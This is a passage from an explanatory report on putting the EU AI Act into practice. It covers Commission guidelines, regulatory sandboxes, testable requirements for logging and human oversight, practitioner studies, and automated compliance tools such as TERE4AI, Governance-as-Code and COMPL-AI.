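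| How to meet the high-risk requirements | Not yet | Announced |
| Responsibilities along the AI supply chain | Not yet | In preparation |

The guidelines on prohibited practices give two contrasting examples. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions. A provider whose software records both sides of a call therefore knows that it has to exclude the employee's voice from the emotion analysis.

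The transparency guidelines came out less than two weeks before the start of the duties they explain. According to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026), they clarify which companies must tell people they are dealing with AI, or mark and label AI-generated content. One of these duties covers AI-generated content on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control. "Human review" is also open to interpretation, since it could mean checking every claim or skimming the text for 20 seconds. A voluntary code of practice supplements the guidelines, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed it.

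The classification guidelines missed their February 2026 deadline, as Duball notes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The gap in the guidelines on the requirements themselves is more serious. A company can now look up examples to check whether Article 14 applies to its product, but the Commission has given no examples of what "effectively overseen" requires.

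None of these guidelines is binding, as the European Commission accepts in its draft. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the classification guidelines. They probably will in most cases, but may not have to. In *Expedia*, a 2012 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a notice from the Commission didn't bind national authorities.

Following the guidelines gives a provider a good argument that it complies with the law, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings. It can legally depart from the guidelines, but will then have to persuade an inspector, who probably knows them, that it still complies.

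### From wording, context and purpose to a checklist

Guidance can also show how to interpret a provision that has no examples. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) does this for Commitment 8 of the code for general-purpose models, which covers who inside a company manages systemic risk. The company must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible appropriate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture".

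The report interprets these provisions based on their ordinary wording, the surrounding text and related law, and their purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality limits a burden to what the aim justifies, and *effet utile* favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect. The report notes how the measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist on the four responsibilities.

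To illustrate the method, suppose a company makes the executive who owns a model's cyberattack risk also responsible for assurance, which means confirming that the company manages that risk properly.

- **Wording:** The Code names four responsibilities, but this doesn't by itself require four people.
- **Context:** The company's management bodies oversee the people with these responsibilities, so they need information they can trust.
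- **Purpose:** Assurance is meant to reveal mistakes, and an executive who checks their own work is likely to miss some or play them down.
- **Other industries:** Banks usually separate the unit that takes a risk from the internal auditors who check how the bank controls it.
- **Checklist item:** "Is the person responsible for assurance independent of the person who owns the risk?"

Proportionality might allow a small company to use an outside auditor instead of hiring someone. If a checklist gives the reason for each item, the company can see that an outside auditor would serve the same purpose. If the checklist gives only the question, the company might tick the box after appointing a second executive who reports to the first.

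### Spain's sandbox and AESIA's guides

In a regulatory sandbox, a company can ask an authority what a legal phrase means for its system before it commits to a design. Article 57 of the AI Act protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage they cause to others. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence of compliance.

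Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act had passed. In April 2025 it selected 12 high-risk systems to take part, in fields including biometrics and employment. AESIA published 16 guides that December. Two are introductions, 13 cover individual duties such as risk management, accuracy and logging, and one contains checklists. The guides draw on work with the participants, technical advisers and the authorities likely to enforce the Act.

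The guides give companies far more detail than the Act does, but they reveal little about how AESIA reached its advice. The guide on human oversight, for example, uses invented systems rather than any of the 12 real ones. This protects trade secrets, but other companies can't see where a participant got stuck, which interpretation it tried first, or why AESIA accepted or rejected it.

The participants also volunteered, so they may have been more careful or better staffed than most companies. Even if all 12 ended up with a good system, this wouldn't show that a company with only the guides would do as well.

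### How a finding reaches other companies

Other companies benefit from a sandbox only if its findings reach them. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) distinguishes several levels of regulatory learning. Individuals acquire skills, companies learn as they prepare to comply, and companies and authorities learn from dealing with each other. At the last level, which the paper calls "meta-learning", all these results are used to revise guidelines, standards or the Act itself.

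Suppose a company in Spain's sandbox asks whether its ranked CV search is high-risk. The answer could travel like this:

1. The company and the authority conclude that the search is high-risk unless it lists results in order of arrival.
2. The authority records this in the exit report.
3. It includes the finding in its annual report to the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states coordinate.
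4. The Commission adds the search to its guidelines as a new example.

The European Commission plans something like the last step. Its draft says the AI Office will collect further cases through sandboxes and the AI Act Service Desk, which answers companies' questions. But the public may not learn the details of a sandbox's finding, because an exit report is published only if both the company and the authority agree, and an annual report may reduce months of work to a sentence. A sandbox in another country may also have reached the opposite conclusion.

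Lewis and colleagues doubt that sandboxes will produce general lessons by themselves, because their main purpose is to help participants manage the risks of innovation. Each country also chooses its sandbox's scope and budget, so several sandboxes may study hiring software while none studies exam scoring. The paper lists 23 ways to develop or revise the rules and 14 kinds of activity that could inform them, and finds a likely flow of information between most pairs of the two. This mapping shows how much coordination the Act needs, but it offers little guidance on where an authority with three staff should start.

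As a remedy, the paper proposes adapting the EU's open-data practices so that authorities can find and combine each other's results. This would help a great deal as sandboxes multiply. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox the size of Spain's, there would be 324 cases, and they would be hard to compare unless the reports described systems and questions in the same terms.

Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required, according to the European Parliament. The number already running depends partly on what counts as a sandbox. France's data protection authority has run one since 2021 that has included AI projects, but it began as a scheme for privacy law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experience with sandboxes at the AI Board on 18 November 2026, so several countries have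 at least started.

### The appliedAI Institute's worked system

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, has published a worked example on a public website that follows one AI system, with a risk classification and Python code. According to the site's *Reader's Guide*, each engineering practice has a box listing the relevant articles of the Act, and each legal requirement has a box listing the relevant practices, so engineers can start from the code and lawyers from the law. The links run both ways because one practice often serves several articles, and one article often needs several practices.

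The sample box links "operational monitoring" to Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to stop the system, because monitoring helps to detect conditions that may call for intervention. An engineer can learn from this link that the monitoring code is relevant to the requirement, but not whether it is enough, since a team could have excellent monitoring and a stop button that doesn't work. The *Reader's Guide* warns that following a practice doesn't guarantee compliance, and that some parts of a requirement may not be suitable for automation.

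The project also leaves out data protection, the extra rules for regulated products, and how to classify a system's risk, so a hospital's supplier would need other guidance for much of its work. But outsiders can correct or extend the site through GitHub, a platform for sharing code, which is harder to do with a PDF published by an authority.

### Three objections to guidance by example

Examples go out of date. The European Commission's overview of the Act now lists nine prohibited practices, but its guidelines on them date from when there were eight. The draft classification guidelines still refer to national sandboxes expected by August 2026, and the *Reader's Guide* still refers to harmonised standards expected by early 2026. This is a good reason to date every example and publish changes, but not much of a reason to leave examples out, since correcting a guideline is much quicker than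 amending a law.

Examples also favour common products. The draft has many on ranking and screening applicants, but somebody with an unusual system has to reason from cases that may not be very similar. AI agents are especially easy to misjudge. Organising CVs, scheduling interviews and sending acknowledgements each appear separately among the draft's exempt examples, so a provider might conclude that an agent doing all three is exempt. That would be wrong if the agent also decides which applicants to offer an interview slot, because it would then be selecting candidates.

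The European Commission addresses this with a general rule instead of another example. It treats linked components as one system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person, and it explicitly applies this rule to agents. The rule covers combinations that nobody could list in advance, so guidelines need general rules as well as examples.

The third objection is that companies may treat examples as a checklist. A provider could copy the wording of the exempt database example to describe its ranked search, without considering whether the exemption applies. The Act makes this somewhat risky. The provider has to document why the exemption applies and why the system doesn't profile people, and register the system in an EU database. An authority can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Stating the deciding feature beside each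 example would probably help more, because a provider would then have to explain why its product has that feature, rather than rely on a similar description.

### Whether guidance makes people agree

If guidance works, people who read it should agree on how to classify a system more often than people who read only the law. Schnitzer and colleagues' study of a classification questionnaire didn't make this comparison.

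In 2023, appliedAI, the group the institute belongs to, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the rules then under discussion. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and found the other 40% unclear. Classifying the same systems again with the Commission's guidelines would show how far the unclear share falls.

Certain deployers, such as public bodies, will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and, according to Uuk, invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test it. If two volunteers assessed the same system separately, the Commission could learn whether the template helps them identify the same risks, as well as whether they find it easy to fill in.

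Any such test has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two lawyers each classify 100 systems, and each calls 20 of them high-risk. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 systems (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

The two lawyers' agreement rate of 84% is only halfway between the rate expected by chance and perfect agreement. They both call the same 12 systems high-risk, but each also picks eight that the other doesn't.

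The test should also use systems that don't appear in the guidelines, since anybody can look up an example that is already there. Somebody needs to work out the right answers separately, because a misleading example can make people agree on the wrong one. For instance, readers of the CV database example might all wrongly conclude that ranked searches are exempt.

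## Turning legal duties into requirements that a development team can test

Suppose a provider has studied the Commission's examples and concluded that its system is high-risk. Article 12 of the AI Act then requires the system's logs to allow "a level of traceability" that is "appropriate to the intended purpose". To build that, developers need a testable requirement, which specifies four things:

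- the actor, meaning the person or component that has to do something;
- the condition under which the actor has to do it;
- a measurable result, precise enough for two testers to agree on whether it occurred;
- the evidence that will show an outsider that it did.

A requirement is testable if people can find out whether the tool meets it. "The hiring tool shall be transparent" identifies the tool but not what it must do. A testable version might be: "When the tool rejects an applicant, it shows the recruiter the three criteria that lowered the score most, within two seconds, and saves a copy of what it showed." This could still be a poor requirement, since the three criteria may not help the recruiter understand the rejection.

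Each requirement also needs traceability, meaning recorded links back to the legal provision behind it and forward to the code, tests and evidence. Article 12 uses "traceability" differently, for the ability to reconstruct what a system did. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, a company with such links could look up which requirements to revise. A developer who wants to delete a slow piece of code can follow the links back to see which legal duty depends on it.

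### From Article 12 to an acceptance test

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or change substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor its operation.

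The traffic software described earlier sometimes cuts crossing times short while slow walkers are still on the road. The table shows how to derive a logging requirement for that fault, and the right-hand column marks each judgement involved. The choices are again invented.

| Step | What the company writes | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the legal words | Logs must help to identify situations that may present a risk | A lawyer decides to treat this purpose separately from monitoring after sale |
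| Name the situation | The software shortens a pedestrian phase while somebody is crossing | The company decides which hazards in its risk file need log entries of their own |
| Choose the events | Every change to a pedestrian phase | Most junctions can't detect walkers, so the company logs all changes, dangerous or not |
| Choose the contents | Junction, time, planned length, actual length, software version | Camera images would reveal more but would also record passers-by, so the company leaves them out |
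| Write the requirement | When the software changes a pedestrian phase, the junction's controller stores an entry with these five fields within one second, even if the network is down for 72 hours | Somebody picks one second and 72 hours |
| Write the acceptance test | Testers trigger 10,000 changes, some during network failures, and compare the log with a separate recording of the lights; no entry may be missing or wrong | Somebody decides how many trials are enough and which failures to simulate |
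| Keep the evidence | Both recordings, the software version and the reasons for the choices above | Somebody decides how much explanation an inspector will need |

If all 10,000 entries in the acceptance test are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the log omits or incorrectly records fewer than about 0.03% of changes under similar conditions.

But the legal purpose was to identify dangerous situations, and the log could pass this test without doing so. If each junction changes a pedestrian phase every two minutes, 400 junctions produce 288,000 entries a day. An analyst can search these for the shortest crossing times, but the entries don't show whether anyone was on the road. A better test would hide 20 dangerous crossings in a simulated week of traffic and require an analyst to find at least 18 from the log. The log would probably fail, and the company would have to add sensors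 or combine the log with other records, such as complaints from pedestrians.

The law leaves less to judgement for remote biometric identification systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A developer can turn that list into database fields almost word for word. Perhaps the only question is whether a staff number is enough to identify someone who verified a result.

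### A start-up with 14 requirements

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a start-up's attempt to turn the Act into development tasks. The company has about ten people in development and related roles and sells AI software that supports training and work in industry. None of its products is high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so the study had access that outsiders rarely get, but Jarvers had a stake in the outcome.

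Jarvers drew 14 requirements from Articles 9 to 15, the transparency duties in Article 50, the monitoring duty in Article 72 and the documentation list in Annex IV. The chief technology officer then helped adapt them to the company. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed the requirements in a 90-minute workshop, the most time management thought it could spare. They split into three groups, wrote down what they already did about each requirement, and proposed what to do next. All eight then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort.

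Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the developers saw the duties. Some duties matched the team's existing goals for the product. The team already met others, often for reasons unrelated to the law. The developers saw the rest as paperwork. Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management all fell in the corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact.

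The developers disliked documentation and formal risk management because they thought these mostly served auditors. They also disliked data governance, which was unclear to them because the company builds on other firms' models instead of training its own.

The study followed one example of each pattern for eight weeks:

| Duty | Pattern | What the team did | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
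| Logging | Matches product goals | Installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what an AI application does | About 32 hours | Developers can trace errors that customers report |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Already met | Checked the chatbot's name, icon and opening message | About 2 hours | A written assessment and no change to the product |
| Technical documentation | Seen as paperwork | Interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the software's structure | About 8 hours | Part of the required file, which the developers thought had "negligible" value beyond compliance |

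The team had limited time even for the popular duty. When the developers ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them one more day, because a longer delay would have put a customer's deadline at risk.

The finished log records which customer organisation used the software but not which person. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos count this as a remaining gap under Article 12. The omission wouldn't breach the article even if the product were high-risk, because the duty to identify people in the log covers only remote biometric identification. The gap is still worth closing in a high-risk product, since without individual users in the log, nobody can use it to check how well a particular overseer catches errors.

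More worryingly, the team counted human oversight among the duties it already met. Users review the AI's output, and the software controls access and takes no action by itself. The first planned step was to document this with screenshots and diagrams. Screenshots can show that a user can correct an error, but not how often users notice one. The team probably agreed so quickly because the requirement had no measurable result.

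The workshop seemed to improve attitudes. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now looked "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The survey asked for names and a colleague was going to read it, so the complaint is probably more informative than the praise.

### Symbolic compliance

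Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos expect developers to treat a duty superficially if they see it as paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem among American employers. In "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992) and the book *Working Law* (2016), she argued that civil rights law banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do about it. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some helped employees, while others mainly showed that the employer took the law seriously. Courts increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked, so employers helped determine what the law meant.

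The AI Act creates some of the same conditions because its duties are vague and most providers assess themselves. The start-up's diagrams would be symbolic in Edelman's sense if the company kept them only for show and let them go out of date.

However, developers' dislike of a duty is a poor test of whether it is symbolic. An inspector who investigates a wrong output needs a diagram of the software, even if the developers already know its structure. A team can also comply symbolically with a duty it likes. The oversight screenshots are a better example of symbolic compliance than the diagrams, because everybody involved could believe that the product was well overseen. If authorities start to accept such screenshots as proof, later providers will have little reason to test their overseers.

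### Other studies of practitioners

For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (2025), Lawo, Neifer and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners in July and August 2024, around the time the AI Act entered into force. One expected two companies to assess the same facts differently. Another asked whether an overseer has to be on duty around the clock or can just read a report on Mondays. Some companies had already found ways to cope, such as using flowcharts to decide whether the Act applied.

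For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) held ten interviews and collected 15 survey responses. Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least "rather important", but only one worked for an organisation that had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. Six relied on documented reviews with checklists, tables or wikis. None collected evidence automatically.

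*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents 12 guidelines for agile teams, which develop software in short cycles. Eleven practitioners rated each guideline from 1 to 5 for how understandable, relevant and feasible it was, and then gave interviews. Most median ratings were 4 or higher, but the median feasibility rating was 3 for two guidelines that add work for the team: documenting how AI influenced a piece of work, and discussing changes in the law at the team's regular review of its own methods.

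The best-rated guideline says that people should review AI outputs "regularly under human oversight". Its median rating was 5 on all three scales, but it doesn't specify an interval, a reviewer or a criterion for passing. An engineer would find it about as hard to test as Article 14. Practitioners can evidently find a guideline clear and still be unable to tell whether they have complied with it.

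Studies this small can reveal problems but can't measure how common they are. If 30% of practitioners had some difficulty, a random sample of seven would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7^7). But a share of six in 15, or 40%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 68%. Even though none of the 15 collected evidence automatically, about 20% of all practitioners could still do so.

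These calculations are also too generous, because none of the samples was random. Lawo and colleagues interviewed seven people, all men living in Germany, and Lai and colleagues warn that their respondents came mostly from organisations already interested in the Act.

### Tools that write requirements or run checks

Researchers and companies have automated different parts of this work:

| Approach | What it examines | What it produces |
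|---|---|---|
| TERE4AI | A system's documentation | A risk category and a list of requirements with links to the Act |
| Governance-as-Code | The system, its data records and its logs | A pass or fail on each of 43 criteria |
| Online compliance checkers | Mostly a user's answers to questions | Usually a risk category and a list of duties |
| COMPL-AI | A language model | Benchmark scores for some of the Act's requirements |

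The open-source tool **TERE4AI** uses a language model to read a system's documentation and propose facts about it, each with a quotation. A person can correct the facts, and an ordinary program then uses them to determine the system's risk category. After that, the language model writes requirements that cite the relevant duties, and a second model checks them.

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested the method in November 2026 on a CV-ranking tool and a medical imaging tool, producing 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37. A majority rated all 37 as correct and complete, 35 as clear and 36 as specific to the system.

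These results are less impressive than they look. The experts weren't lawyers, and they judged a requirement's completeness only against the duties it cited, so a duty that the tool had overlooked couldn't lower the score. The study also didn't compare the tool with another tool or with a language model used on its own. Since nearly all the ratings were high, the experts' agreement on correctness and completeness was no better than chance, and the ratings can't show which requirements were better. The second model agreed with the majority no more often than a judge that approved everything would have.

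The experts also disagreed about the medical imaging tool's risk category. Three of the five agreed with TERE4AI that it was high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell. If it is prohibited, the 124 requirements that TERE4AI wrote for it are useless, even if they are clear.

The study covers only part of the traceability that a company needs. The experts could compare each requirement with the legal text it cited, but nobody tested the links from requirements to code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV-ranking tool refer to program files that no expert opened.

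**Governance-as-Code.** Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, start at the other end, with checks that run automatically before each release and during operation. Each result goes into a record with the article it concerns. If a criterion depends on a number that the Act doesn't supply, the provider has to declare the number and justify it. For robustness, the pass mark is

max(floor, baseline − tolerance).

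The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its documentation, the tolerance is how far performance may fall below it, and the floor is the lowest pass mark allowed, taken from a published benchmark or a future standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, the tolerance is 3 points and the floor is 85%. The pass mark is then 92%. If the provider had claimed only 88%, the pass mark would be 85%. A lower claim therefore makes the test easier, and only the floor, which somebody still has to choose, limits how easy it can get.

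The evaluation compared the checks with a manual audit of two systems. The audit found eight problems in an advisory chatbot and four in a program that writes marketing texts, and the automated checks found all 12. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72. The results are promising, but two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy don't report whether they set their criteria before they knew the audit's findings. The comparison also can't reveal problems that both methods missed.

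One of the eight findings shows how much a seemingly precise check can depend on interpretation. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 answers a day. The software calculated how many they should review to "detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence" and flagged 50 as far too few. That wording could mean seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, or estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points. For the first, 59 reviews are enough for 95% confidence, and 50 already give a 92% chance. The second requires about 385.

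**Online compliance checkers.** Many small companies probably encounter the EU AI Act through a free website. One popular checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 12 such tools and ran six invented cases through the eight that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

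Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on prohibited practices and on high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is right because a website doesn't have all the facts, but the reports often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the question. Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", only 52 gave an instruction that a user could follow. Most of the others restated duties, such as Article 14's requirement for human oversight.

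One chatbot in the study classified the same system as prohibited or as high-risk, depending on which language model it ran on. Tao and colleagues measured which articles the tools covered and didn't try to determine the right legal answer for every report, so their figures don't measure how often the tools are wrong. The researchers recommend using the tools only for a first orientation.

COMPL-AI, published in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich and partner organisations, translates principles of the EU AI Act into technical requirements for language models and matches these with benchmarks. The researchers originally evaluated 12 models and found weaknesses in areas such as robustness and fairness. Newer models have since replaced those 12, so the scores are of little use for judging current products, but a company can run the same kind of benchmark on a new model.

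Tao and colleagues included COMPL-AI among their 12 tools. It improves on the questionnaires by testing a model's behaviour instead of relying on the user's description. For example, it gives a score for resilience to cyberattacks under Articles 15 and 55. It doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk, and it doesn't cover logging. Its larger limitation is that it tests models, while the high-risk requirements apply to whole systems. Tao and colleagues count COMPL-AI as covering human oversight, but benchmarking a model doesn't involve a human overseer.

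### Whether the legal meaning survives

All four approaches assume that a duty keeps its legal meaning when somebody turns it into a requirement, a question or a score. One way to test this assumption is to ask what follows if a system fails the check and if it passes.

| Duty | Possible check | If the system fails | If the system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | A log exists and receives new entries | The provider has breached the duty | The log exists, but it may omit the events that matter |
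| Record who verified a biometric match | Every match has the verifiers' names | The provider has breached the duty | The provider has met the duty, if the names are correct |
| Examine data for bias | A chatbot's answers don't vary with the user's apparent age, sex, income or origin | Somebody has to find out why they vary | Bias may exist in features that nobody measured |
| Make oversight effective | The stop button works and overseers have had training | Oversight is probably inadequate | Overseers may still miss most errors |

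A test preserves the meaning of a legal duty best when the duty describes something software can observe, such as whether a log entry exists. Even then, the test is usually better at revealing a breach than at proving compliance.

The bias check can mislead in both directions. Paul and Nandy measured eight features of the advisory chatbot's answers and found that three varied with the user's implied demographics, including how strongly the chatbot warned of risk. They list income among the attributes their method varies. A good adviser should probably warn somebody on a low income more strongly against a large loan, so a stronger warning alone doesn't prove discrimination. Different warnings for men and women in the same financial position would be much harder to defend. The check is useful for finding answers to examine, but a person has to make the legal judgement.

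The assumption fails most clearly for human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* breaks the Act's duties into activities that a company can verify, and classifies each as either a control, which concerns procedures and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that the system keeps an audit trail. A company could automate several of them, but none measures how many errors the overseers catch. The forced-error tests described earlier measure this, but they take up overseers' time, so they can't run automatically before every release.

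### Whether automation frees the experts

Supporters of automated checks can reply that software should do the routine work to give experts more time for duties like this one. Paul and Nandy's figures partly support them. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged, and the company saved 54 hours compared with the manual audit. At two minutes per output, an overseer needs four hours for an oversight test with 120 outputs, 30 of them wrong, so the saved time would be enough to test 13 overseers.

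The company might also spend less on compliance. The 14 hours went on failed checks, and nothing prompts experts who look only at failures to ask whether a passed check means much. This is a kind of automation bias among the compliance staff. Paul and Nandy themselves warn that a pass certifies only the criteria people have encoded, at the thresholds they have declared.

A company could reduce this problem by recording, beside each passed check, which part of the duty the check leaves open and who last examined that part. For the traffic software, the entry might read: "The stop button works. Overseers caught 18 of 30 planted faults in March; the safety manager judged this too low and ordered a new display." A person has to judge whether 18 is enough, but the release software can block a release if nobody has tested the overseers in the past six months or if the display has changed since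 the last test.
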